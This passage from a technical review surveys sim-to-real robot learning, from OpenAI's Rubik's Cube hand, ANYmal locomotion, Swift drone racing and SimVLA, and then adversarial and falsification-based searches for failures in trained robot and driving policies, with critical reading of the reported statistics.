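| Automatic ranges, months (XL) | Sensors inside the cube | 17.8 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Automatic ranges, months (XXL) | Sensors inside the cube | 26.8 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Same XXL policy | Cameras | 12.8 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

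The main success rates, 60 percent for a 15-turn scramble and 20 percent for a 26-turn one, both come from the XXL policy with a cube whose built-in sensors measured its face angles. The 20 percent rate is two successes in ten trials, which fits a true rate anywhere from about 3 to 56 percent. It also understates how reliable the hand was at each step, because the sequence was long. If every step were equally hard, a hand that failed on one step in 27 would complete all 43 steps about a fifth of the time.

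The table doesn't show that wide ranges caused the better results. Among policies trained for the same two weeks, automatic ranges raised the average only from 1.8 to 3.8 steps. The successful policies trained for months on more computers, while the researchers also changed the network, the simulator and the randomization algorithm. The total experience came to roughly 13,000 simulated years. By the researchers' measure, the XL and XXL policies had almost equally wide ranges, and the gap between their averages is small enough to be chance.

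The easier block task gives better evidence for automatic ranges. After about 14 days of training with identical settings, the hand averaged 13.3 targets with automatic ranges and 2.7 with manually set ones. The manual ranges dated from 2018, and nobody had retuned them for the rebuilt hand. Akkaya and colleagues also reran the original 2018 policy, which had been trained on randomized physics. It averaged 4.0 targets, down from 18.8 on the earlier setup, even though the rebuilt hand was the same model. They think that changes to the hardware and the simulation caused the drop.

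The effect of randomizing the images is much clearer. When the researchers trained the vision network without it, the average error in the cube's orientation was 4 degrees on simulated images and 129 degrees on real ones, about what a random guess would give. With randomized images, the error was 6.5 degrees on simulated images and 7.8 degrees on real ones.

### The glove, the blanket and the giraffe

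The researchers also disturbed the hand while it worked on the Rubik's Cube. They put a rubber glove on it, tied some of its fingers together, covered the hand and cube with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a plush giraffe. OpenAI's announcement, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), describes the giraffe as something the system never saw in training. Akkaya and colleagues write that the hand could still complete several flips and rotations under each disturbance, but they did not measure how much worse it did.

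Some of these disturbances were closer to the training conditions than they look. The glove changes friction and finger shape, and the simulator had varied friction and the sizes of the hand's parts. Training had also applied random forces to the cube, similar to pushes from the giraffe, although it had not simulated the giraffe itself. The tied fingers are a harder case because they remove movements that the policy had always been able to make.

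### Signs that the hand's policy used its memory

The policy is recurrent, like the one that turned the block. To test whether it identified the dynamics during an episode, Akkaya and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated trials of up to 50 cube flips each. The first flip took about 5.6 seconds on average, and later ones settled at about 4 seconds. These averages include only trials that reached all 50 flips, because losing the harder simulations partway through could have made later flips look faster even without learning. The hand was also most likely to fail during the first few flips.

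They then interfered after the 10th and 30th flips:

- When they erased the network's memory, the next flip took longer and the following ones sped up again. The hand rarely failed, probably because it already held the cube well.
- When they redrew the physical parameters without erasing the memory, flips also slowed down, and failures were more common than after an erasure. The policy was probably still acting on the old dynamics.
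- When they disabled a random joint, failures jumped and then declined. Performance never quite reached that of trials in which the joint had been broken from the start.

The last two tests are more informative, because erasing the memory also removes anything else stored there. The researchers also tried to predict physical parameters from the policy's memory, as OpenAI had done with the block. At the start of an episode, they could predict whether the cube was larger or smaller than average little better than by guessing. Within seconds, the predictions were right more than 80 percent of the time. For the cube's mass, accuracy stayed between 50 and 60 percent, perhaps because mass matters less when the hand turns the cube slowly. In block-turning policies, accuracy on size rose from 68 to 83 percent as the training ranges widened.

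All of these tests ran in simulators with known parameters. They make it likely that the policy adjusted to the real hand in the same way, but the researchers did not erase the policy's memory on the real robot, which would have shown how much the adjustment contributed there.

### Walking over rough ground

In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) trained a controller for ANYmal, a four-legged robot from ETH Zurich. The controller uses joint sensors and a motion sensor in the body, but no cameras. They randomized physical parameters and used a learned model of the joint controllers, as earlier work on walking robots had, but found that these methods "were not sufficient" for rough terrain.

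They gave the network a history of sensor readings instead of a single snapshot. They also trained a privileged teacher with access to the ground's shape, the contact forces and the friction, then trained the network, as the student, to reproduce the teacher's actions and its internal summary of the terrain. A policy trained without a teacher failed to learn to walk in a reasonable time. Finally, they used a terrain curriculum that keeps the simulated hills, steps and stairs at a difficulty where the policy makes progress between 50 and 90 percent of the time.

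The simulated ground was always rigid, but the real robot walked through mud, snow, moss, running water and thick vegetation with no further training. In a forest, the robot's previous, hand-designed controller often failed on loose branches and mud, while the learned one never did. It was also faster, at 0.45 metres per second on moss and 0.34 on mud, compared with 0.20 on both for the previous controller. Two robots ran the learned controller for four one-hour missions without failure in an underground robotics competition organised by DARPA, the US defence research agency. This is encouraging but limited evidence of reliability, because a controller with a 30 percent chance of failing on each mission would still complete all four about one time in four.

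Lee and colleagues tested the robot outside its training conditions by strapping 10 kilograms to it, about 23 percent of its weight. They had never simulated this load. In ten trials at each step height, the loaded robot could still climb steps of up to 13.4 centimetres with the learned controller, but none with the older one. On flat ground, the learned controller's average heading error stayed within 10 degrees with or without the load.

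These comparisons set a learned controller against a hand-designed one, so they can't separate the effects of randomization, the teacher, the curriculum and the motor model. They do show that a policy can cope with mud without training on simulated mud. One possible reason is that mud affects the robot much as a mixture of uneven ground, low friction and outside forces does, all of which were in the teacher's training. However, the controller could only trot, and Lee and colleagues write that it would walk off a cliff if told to.

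*RMA* (rapid motor adaptation; Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) reached a similar result with a different method on A1, a smaller commercial quadruped. In simulation, the walking policy receives a compressed description of the friction, load, motor strength and terrain. On the robot, a second network estimates that description from the last half second of movement, so the policy can adapt as it walks, with no training in the real world. The robot crossed sand, mud and tall grass without a failure, but succeeded in only 70 percent of trials going down steps on a hiking trail and 80 percent crossing piles of cement and pebbles.

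Comparing several systems can show that a training ingredient isn't always needed. *SleepWalking* (2026), a study of blind walking, describes a two-legged robot that climbed real stairs after its trainers added random stair-like terrain to the simulator. It also describes DreamWaQ, a quadruped method that replaces the teacher and student with a single stage of training. One weakness of two-stage training, it notes, is that a student's small mistakes may lead it into situations that the teacher's own runs never covered. Lee and colleagues guarded against this by letting the student act during its training while the teacher labelled each situation with the right action.

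ETH Zurich's group kept the teacher policy when it added vision to the robot's controller. In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2022), the teacher again has perfect information in simulation and learns to follow random speed commands over randomly generated terrain. The simulator ends an episode if the robot's body hits the ground or tilts too far, or if a motor exceeds its torque limit.

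### Racing drones against champions

Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) describe Swift, an autonomous racing drone, in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*. Swift flew against three human champions on an indoor track with seven gates and won 15 of 25 races. It lost four races by hitting the opponent, four by hitting a gate and two by flying slower.

Swift relied on real data more directly than the walking robots did. The researchers trained a policy in simulation, flew it on the real track and recorded where the simulator was wrong. They modelled the errors in the drone's estimate of its own position as random, and the errors in its predicted motion as a fixed function of its state and commands. They then continued training in the corrected simulator. The random part works like domain randomization with a distribution fitted to the robot, so it mainly covers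 the errors of this drone on this track.

The 25 races show that this combination can match the best humans at one task. They give little evidence of how it would perform on a new track or in different lighting, since the policy had trained for this course and its vision depended on the surroundings looking as they had before. The human pilots could also recover from a crash and keep flying, which Swift had not been trained to do.

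### Humanoids and household robots

Recent humanoid work often uses the same teacher-student training as quadruped work. In *Learning Bipedal Locomotion on Gear-Driven Humanoid Robot Using Foot-Mounted IMUs* (2025), the teacher receives five steps of ordinary sensor readings and five steps of privileged information. The student receives only the last 100 steps of sensor readings, from which it learns to imitate the teacher and reconstruct the privileged information. Reinforcement learning then improves the student further, letting it correct for what it can't observe instead of only copying a better-informed policy. The paper reports that fine-tuning the whole student network worked better on this robot than fine-tuning only its final part.

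For manipulation, researchers increasingly calibrate the simulator before they randomize it. In *SimVLA*, Baik and Lee (2026) cite Lin and colleagues' 2025 work on humanoids with dexterous hands as an example of calibration that matches recorded joint movements. Baik and Lee's own kitchen robot has two arms on a wheeled base and runs a vision-language-action policy. They ran 4,096 simulated robots with different settings through the same motions as the real one and kept the settings that matched it best. On ten other recorded motions, this cut the average error in the position of the robot's hands from 83 to 13 millimetres.

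Baik and Lee then used a motion planner to generate about 200,000 demonstrations, or 2,778 hours of robot data, across 100 simulated houses. They varied object weight from 0.1 to 0.5 kilograms, friction, the strength of the arm controllers, camera position and angle, lighting, cabinet height and the position of the cabinet handles. The objects included 80 kinds of mug. The policy also learned from a million automatically generated questions about the simulated scenes, such as how far away an object is. Finally, they ran the trained policy in other simulated homes and added those runs to its training data.

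The robot's policy was trained without real demonstrations and tested in real kitchens on tasks that included putting a mug in a sink and pouring from a bottle into a mug. It was compared with π0.5, an existing vision-language-action model that was trained further on 200 real demonstrations of each task from one mock kitchen. The table shows the total number of successful trials across all tasks in each setting.

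| Real setting | SimVLA | π0.5 with 200 real demonstrations per task |
|---|---|---|
| Mock kitchen, as in the demonstrations | 38 of 100 | 58 of 100 |
| Mock kitchen, objects and furniture moved | 41 of 100 | 26 of 100 |
| Mock kitchen, backgrounds and lighting changed | 35 of 100 | 37 of 100 |
| Pantry | 26 of 60 | 3 of 60 |
| Real home | 9 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

SimVLA's success rate hardly changed between settings, while π0.5's fell sharply outside the kitchen where its demonstrations came from. SimVLA failed in more than half the trials in every setting. In the real home, it put the mug in the sink in six of ten trials and poured from the bottle in three of ten. Baik and Lee emphasize a more lenient measure, the share of each task's stages that the robot completes. SimVLA also leads on this measure when the backgrounds and lighting change.

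The comparison is between a policy trained in many simulated kitchens and one that finished training in a single real kitchen. A model trained on real demonstrations from dozens of homes might have been as robust, but collecting the data would have cost far more. The result therefore supports simulation as a cheap source of variety more than it supports any particular kind of randomization.

Baik and Lee removed some of the other parts of the training. In the unchanged mock kitchen, successes fell from 38 to 14 of 100 without the policy's own simulated runs, and to 7 without the first stage of training. They did not isolate the individual randomized factors, which they list as a limitation, so their results don't show whether varying the objects' mass and friction helped.

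## Searches for failures in trained policies

To search for failures, researchers freeze a trained policy and use an optimizer to look for conditions that make it fail. Grid tests and demonstrations instead use conditions chosen in advance or drawn at random. Researchers have searched over starting poses, pushes, sensor errors, object shapes and the behaviour of other traffic. Some searches quickly found failures in policies that had passed a thousand or more random tests. Retraining usually fixed these failures with few drawbacks, but new searches sometimes found others.

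### Failures that random tests miss

If a policy fails in a fraction p of episodes, the chance that n random tests all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95 percent confidence that p is below 1 in 1,000 therefore needs about 3,000 tests without a failure. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car that must crash less than once in 100 million miles, which its makers would have to drive at least that far to check.

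In one study, researchers trained five policies, for up to 300,000 episodes each, to keep a simulated humanoid standing from a random starting pose. The median policy fell once in 110,000 episodes. A tester who ran that policy for another 300,000 random episodes would still have a 7 percent chance of seeing no fall.

Uesato and colleagues trained a network to predict how likely a humanoid is to fall from a given pose. The network learns from the failures of earlier versions of the policy, from partway through training, which fail much more often. The search draws many poses, runs the policy from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats until the humanoid falls. It found a fall after a median of 33 episodes. This took about 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the network, compared with 77 hours for random testing. In a driving simulator, the search needed 5 episodes to find a crash,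 while random testing needed 1,000.

The search draws its poses from the same distribution as the random tests, so random testing would eventually have found these falls too. Uesato and colleagues therefore also used the search to estimate how common the falls are, reweighting episodes as DORAEMON does to correct for the poses that the search favours. With this correction, 15,000 episodes were enough to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three, while random testing needed 510,000. They also compared 50 versions of the policy. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them and so could not rank those 36, while the corrected search picked out a version that was more than three times as reliable.

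This method works only if the finished policy fails in ways similar to its earlier versions. A kind of failure that appeared only late in training would get a low predicted risk.

### A new adversary for a finished walker

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, trained adversaries against controllers for the ANYmal quadruped. Because the controller is fixed, training the adversary is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, without the cycles that can occur when the controller and adversary both learn.

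The simplest controller tested had no cameras and walked a robot over flat ground at 0.4 metres per second. Four standard tests applied forces of up to 100 newtons along each axis: a constant push, random pushes, pushes at full strength in random directions, and short impacts. None made the robot fall in 1,000 trials, but a learned adversary with the same force limit made it fall every time.

Shi and colleagues trained another controller with random forces of up to 100 newtons that changed five times a second. It withstood stronger attacks than a controller trained without the random forces, but a learned adversary limited to 100 newtons still made it fall. *Keep on Going* (2025) reports a similar result for simulated humanoids, using the same types and sizes of disturbance for the random and learned attacks. The learned attack broke policies trained with domain randomization, while random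 disturbances had no effect on policies trained against the adversary.

The reason is probably timing. A push matters most when the robot has one foot in the air and is already leaning, and several pushes have to come in the right order. Random forces rarely meet these conditions.

Shi and colleagues then attacked the camera-equipped ANYmal controller that ETH Zurich's group had used in the DARPA underground competition. The controller had rarely failed in the field. The adversary could change the speed commands by up to 0.5 metres per second, add up to 3 degrees of error to the robot's estimate of its orientation, and push on the feet with up to 15 newtons. The adversary never succeeded with only one of these, but it did with any two. A grid that changes one quantity at a time would have missed these failures.

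They tested the attack on the real robot, using only the commands and the orientation errors because they could not reproduce the simulated forces. The robot lost its balance in both simulation and reality with errors of up to 3 degrees, but stayed up in both when they scaled the errors down to 2 degrees. The real robot's orientation error reached almost 3 degrees even on flat indoor ground, so the errors used in the attack were realistic.

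### Searching over bodies and objects

An optimizer can also search over the robot's physical parameters. *Rigid Body Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes how Azakami and colleagues varied the lengths and thicknesses of simulated legged robots' body parts. They used differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidates and combines the best ones, and found bodies close to the original that fell over under the unchanged controller. Such a search can vary many parameters at once, which a grid cannot.

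Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched over the shapes of objects that a robot arm handles in *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*. Their method bends an object's surface by moving a few points, tests each new shape in simulation with the frozen policy, and starts the next round from the shapes with the lowest success rates. Limits on the deformation keep objects such as screwdrivers recognizable. On a real arm, these shapes lowered the success rate from 90 percent to as low as 22.5 percent.

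### Falsification against a written rule

Falsification searches for a run that violates a formal specification, such as "the car never collides and never drives backwards". The specification is written in temporal logic, which can also express rules about the order and timing of events. To guide the search, the falsifier gives each run a margin, which is positive if the run obeys the specification and negative if not. For the car, the margin is the smallest distance to a violation at any time during the run. A run whose smallest gap is one metre has a lower margin than one whose smallest gap is ten metres, although neither run includes a crash.

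The units affect where the search looks. Suppose a car's smallest gap in a run is 6 metres and its lowest speed is 5 metres per second. By the raw numbers, it came closer to reversing than to colliding. But if its top speed is 40 metres per second and it can brake at 10 m/s², it could close the gap in 0.15 seconds and would need 0.5 seconds to stop, so in time it was closer to colliding. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) uses this kind of conversion to time for ships that must obey the international collision rules. These rules apply only when two ships meet in a particular way, so a ship that meets no other ship obeys them trivially. The search therefore looks first for an encounter to which the rule applies, and only then for a violation.

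Wang, Nair and Althoff (2020), in *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, used falsification as the adversary in training. Their policies control a car's acceleration behind another vehicle on a straight highway lane. One is a braking assistant, and the other is a cruise control that also has to keep up with the traffic. The training works as follows:

1. Train the policy for 200,000 steps without an adversary.
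2. Draw starting positions, starting speeds and acceleration patterns for the leading vehicle, and compute the margin of each run.
3. Keep the runs with the smallest margins, shift the sampling distribution towards them and draw again.
4. Train the policy further on the scenarios found, and search again after every ten updates.

Wang and colleagues compared this method with ordinary training (PPO) and with RARL, training ten policies with each method. The table gives the share of test scenarios that ended in a collision. Each test set had 28,037 scenarios, which either were recorded on German highways or had random accelerations of the leading vehicle.

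| System and test traffic | Ordinary training | RARL | Falsification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking, recorded | 4.59% | 2.70% | 0.015% |
| Braking, random | 6.05% | 3.59% | 0.025% |
| Cruise control, recorded | 0.24% | 0.17% | 0 |
| Cruise control, random | 0.33% | 0.26% | 0 |

On recorded traffic, the braking assistant's collisions fell from about 1,290 per policy to about 4. Wang and colleagues think falsification beat RARL because RARL's adversary searches for low rewards, which need not come from dangerous situations. That can't explain the braking results, because the only penalty there was for colliding or reversing, so both adversaries were searching for the same events. A more likely explanation is that the margin guides the falsifier even when no run ends in a crash. The falsifier could also choose the starting gap.

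Wang and colleagues did not choose the test scenarios by searching for failures. They also did not run a new falsification against the finished policies, reasoning that a policy is bound to do badly in scenarios chosen to defeat it. The table therefore shows that collisions became rare in ordinary and random traffic, but not that they became hard to find by searching. Even zero collisions in 28,037 scenarios is compatible with a true collision rate of about 1 in 9,000.

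### Retraining on the failures

Shi and colleagues continued training the camera-equipped controller in simulation, replacing the random disturbances with the learned adversary 5 percent of the time. They kept this share low because too many attacks make a robot overly cautious. New adversaries trained against the retrained controller failed, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. The retrained controller also kept walking on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where the original had quickly lost its balance.

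The drawbacks were small. The average error in following speed commands changed by −0.006 to +0.008 metres per second across four terrains, and the average joint torque changed by −1.76 to +0.42 newton metres.

They first trained their simpler controller with random pushes only from roughly in front or behind. An adversary made it fall by pushing it to the left. After retraining, it resisted those pushes, but a second adversary exposed a remaining weakness to pushes to the right. A second round of retraining made it more robust on both sides. The first round had overfit the controller to its training adversary, a problem that training against a population of adversaries is also meant to prevent.

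Goel and colleagues retrained their policies on individual shapes. In simulation, this raised success on the chosen shape by up to 60 percentage points without reducing performance on the original object. On the real arm, success recovered to as much as 90 percent. Since each retraining targets one shape, these figures don't show how many other shapes would still cause failures.

Replaying old failures is a poor way to check whether a policy has been fixed. Uesato and colleagues tested their humanoids on every starting pose that had caused a fall during training. This often found failures sooner than random testing, but one policy had learned to handle all of those poses and still fell from others.

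### Adversaries that the policy never met

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) tests this kind of overfitting on a larger scale. Its method, ADV-0, trains a driving policy against an adversary that controls another road user in scenarios reconstructed from real driving logs. The adversary starts as a model of ordinary traffic. It proposes several paths for the road user, favours those that would lower the policy's return, and learns to propose more like them.

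The table gives crash rates in percent, averaged over six learning algorithms with five seeds each. CAT and SAGE are other methods of generating attacks, and the heuristic attack follows a hand-designed rule. No policy in the table had trained against SAGE.

| Trained against | Recorded traffic | ADV-0 attacks | CAT attacks | SAGE attacks | Heuristic attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 20.9 | 37.4 | 36.8 | 33.9 | 31.0 |
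| Heuristic attacks | 20.1 | 33.1 | 31.1 | 31.2 | 27.9 |
| CAT attacks | 18.3 | 33.2 | 31.3 | 30.7 | 26.1 |
| ADV-0, adversary does not learn | 16.7 | 31.7 | 29.9 | 27.0 | 23.9 |
| ADV-0, adversary learns | 15.9 | 28.9 | 27.1 | 26.3 | 21.7 |

ADV-0 with a learning adversary had the lowest crash rate in every column. The paper says the other methods do well against their own attacks and worse against unfamiliar ones, but the crash rates hardly support this. If a policy had overfitted to its training adversary, its advantage over the policy trained on recorded traffic would be largest against that adversary. Training against heuristic attacks lowered the crash rate by 3.1 points against those attacks and by 5.7 points against CAT. Training against CAT lowered it by 5.5 points against CAT and by 3.2 to 4.9 points against the others. This may be because all of these attacks steer other traffic,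 so they differ less from one another than pushes from the left and the right do. None of them changes the car's brakes or the grip of the road, so the table gives no evidence about unfamiliar dynamics.

Attacks still raised the best policy's crash rate from 16 percent to between 22 and 29 percent. A stronger adversary, which had also learned during training, lowered this policy's reward by a further 2.5 percent, compared with 4.9 percent for the policy trained without a learning adversary.

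The study also tested policies on dangerous situations picked from the real logs rather than designed by an adversary. With other traffic reacting to the car, near misses occurred in 63 percent of these scenarios for ADV-0, 83 percent for CAT and 90 percent for the policy trained on recorded traffic. Retraining two existing motion planners, PlanTF and SMART, with ADV-0 reduced their crash rates from 36 to 26 percent and from 40 to 31 percent, respectively, but made their driving somewhat less efficient.

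### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds no failures may mean that the policy is robust or that the search was poor. When Shi and colleagues gave their adversary the negative of the robot's reward, as RARL does, it never made the robot fall. It learned to make the robot walk badly, because most of the reward depends on details such as following the commanded speed. An adversary rewarded directly for falls did make the robot fall under the same policy.

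Human testers are not a reliable substitute for an adversary. Shi and colleagues taught 100 volunteers with a background in robotics how to use the system, then gave each five minutes to topple the simple simulated controller with joysticks. Only three succeeded. The fastest of them took 4 seconds on average, while an adversary with similar limits on its speed and information took 1.4 seconds.

How well a learned attack works also depends on its settings. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) reports a grid search over the settings of three attack methods. For one method, the grid has 200 combinations, each requiring two million training steps. A single training run with default settings that finds no attack is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

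Shortcuts that reduce the computation a search needs can cause it to miss worse failures. ADV-0 estimates the harm of each candidate path from the policy's recent behaviour instead of simulating each one. In a check with 12,800 full simulations, the policy's average return was 29.9 against the attacks chosen this way and 27.6 against the worst candidates. The candidates might also not have included the worst possible path.

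Each of Shi and colleagues' training runs tended to settle on a single attack. By changing the adversary's reward, they got it to make the robot fall, hit its own leg or overload a knee motor. They state that their method is not guaranteed to find every weakness, and they did not attack the camera controller's 208 terrain height measurements. *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025) applies a search that collects many different solutions instead of one best solution. According to that paper, only a few studies have tried to generate failure cases for legged robots.

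### When a failure could not happen

A search can also find failures that depend on conditions that will never occur. Without restrictions, Shi and colleagues' adversary switched its disturbances back and forth between their limits, which real sensor errors rarely do. They therefore limited how fast the disturbances could change and penalized abrupt responses in the adversary's network. Their test confirmed that the attack worked on the real robot. Few of the other failures described here have been tested on hardware.

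No policy can avoid every crash in traffic, so Wang and colleagues always started the leading vehicle at a safe distance, computed from both speeds, a maximum braking rate of 10 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. If the rear car travels at 30 m/s and the front car at 20 m/s, that distance is 34 metres. With this start, a better policy could have avoided any collision that occurred. The ship study requires the adversary to obey its own traffic rules. It uses only one adversary because, with several ships, a policy might have to break one rule to obey another.

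ADV-0 keeps its adversary close to a model of normal traffic. This makes the attacks more plausible, but the search may miss behaviour to which the model assigns very low probability. A theorem in the paper states that the return in real traffic is at least the return under attack minus a penalty for the adversary's distance from the traffic model. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a Kullback–Leibler divergence of only 0.01, the penalty is 14 times the largest possible state value, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee.
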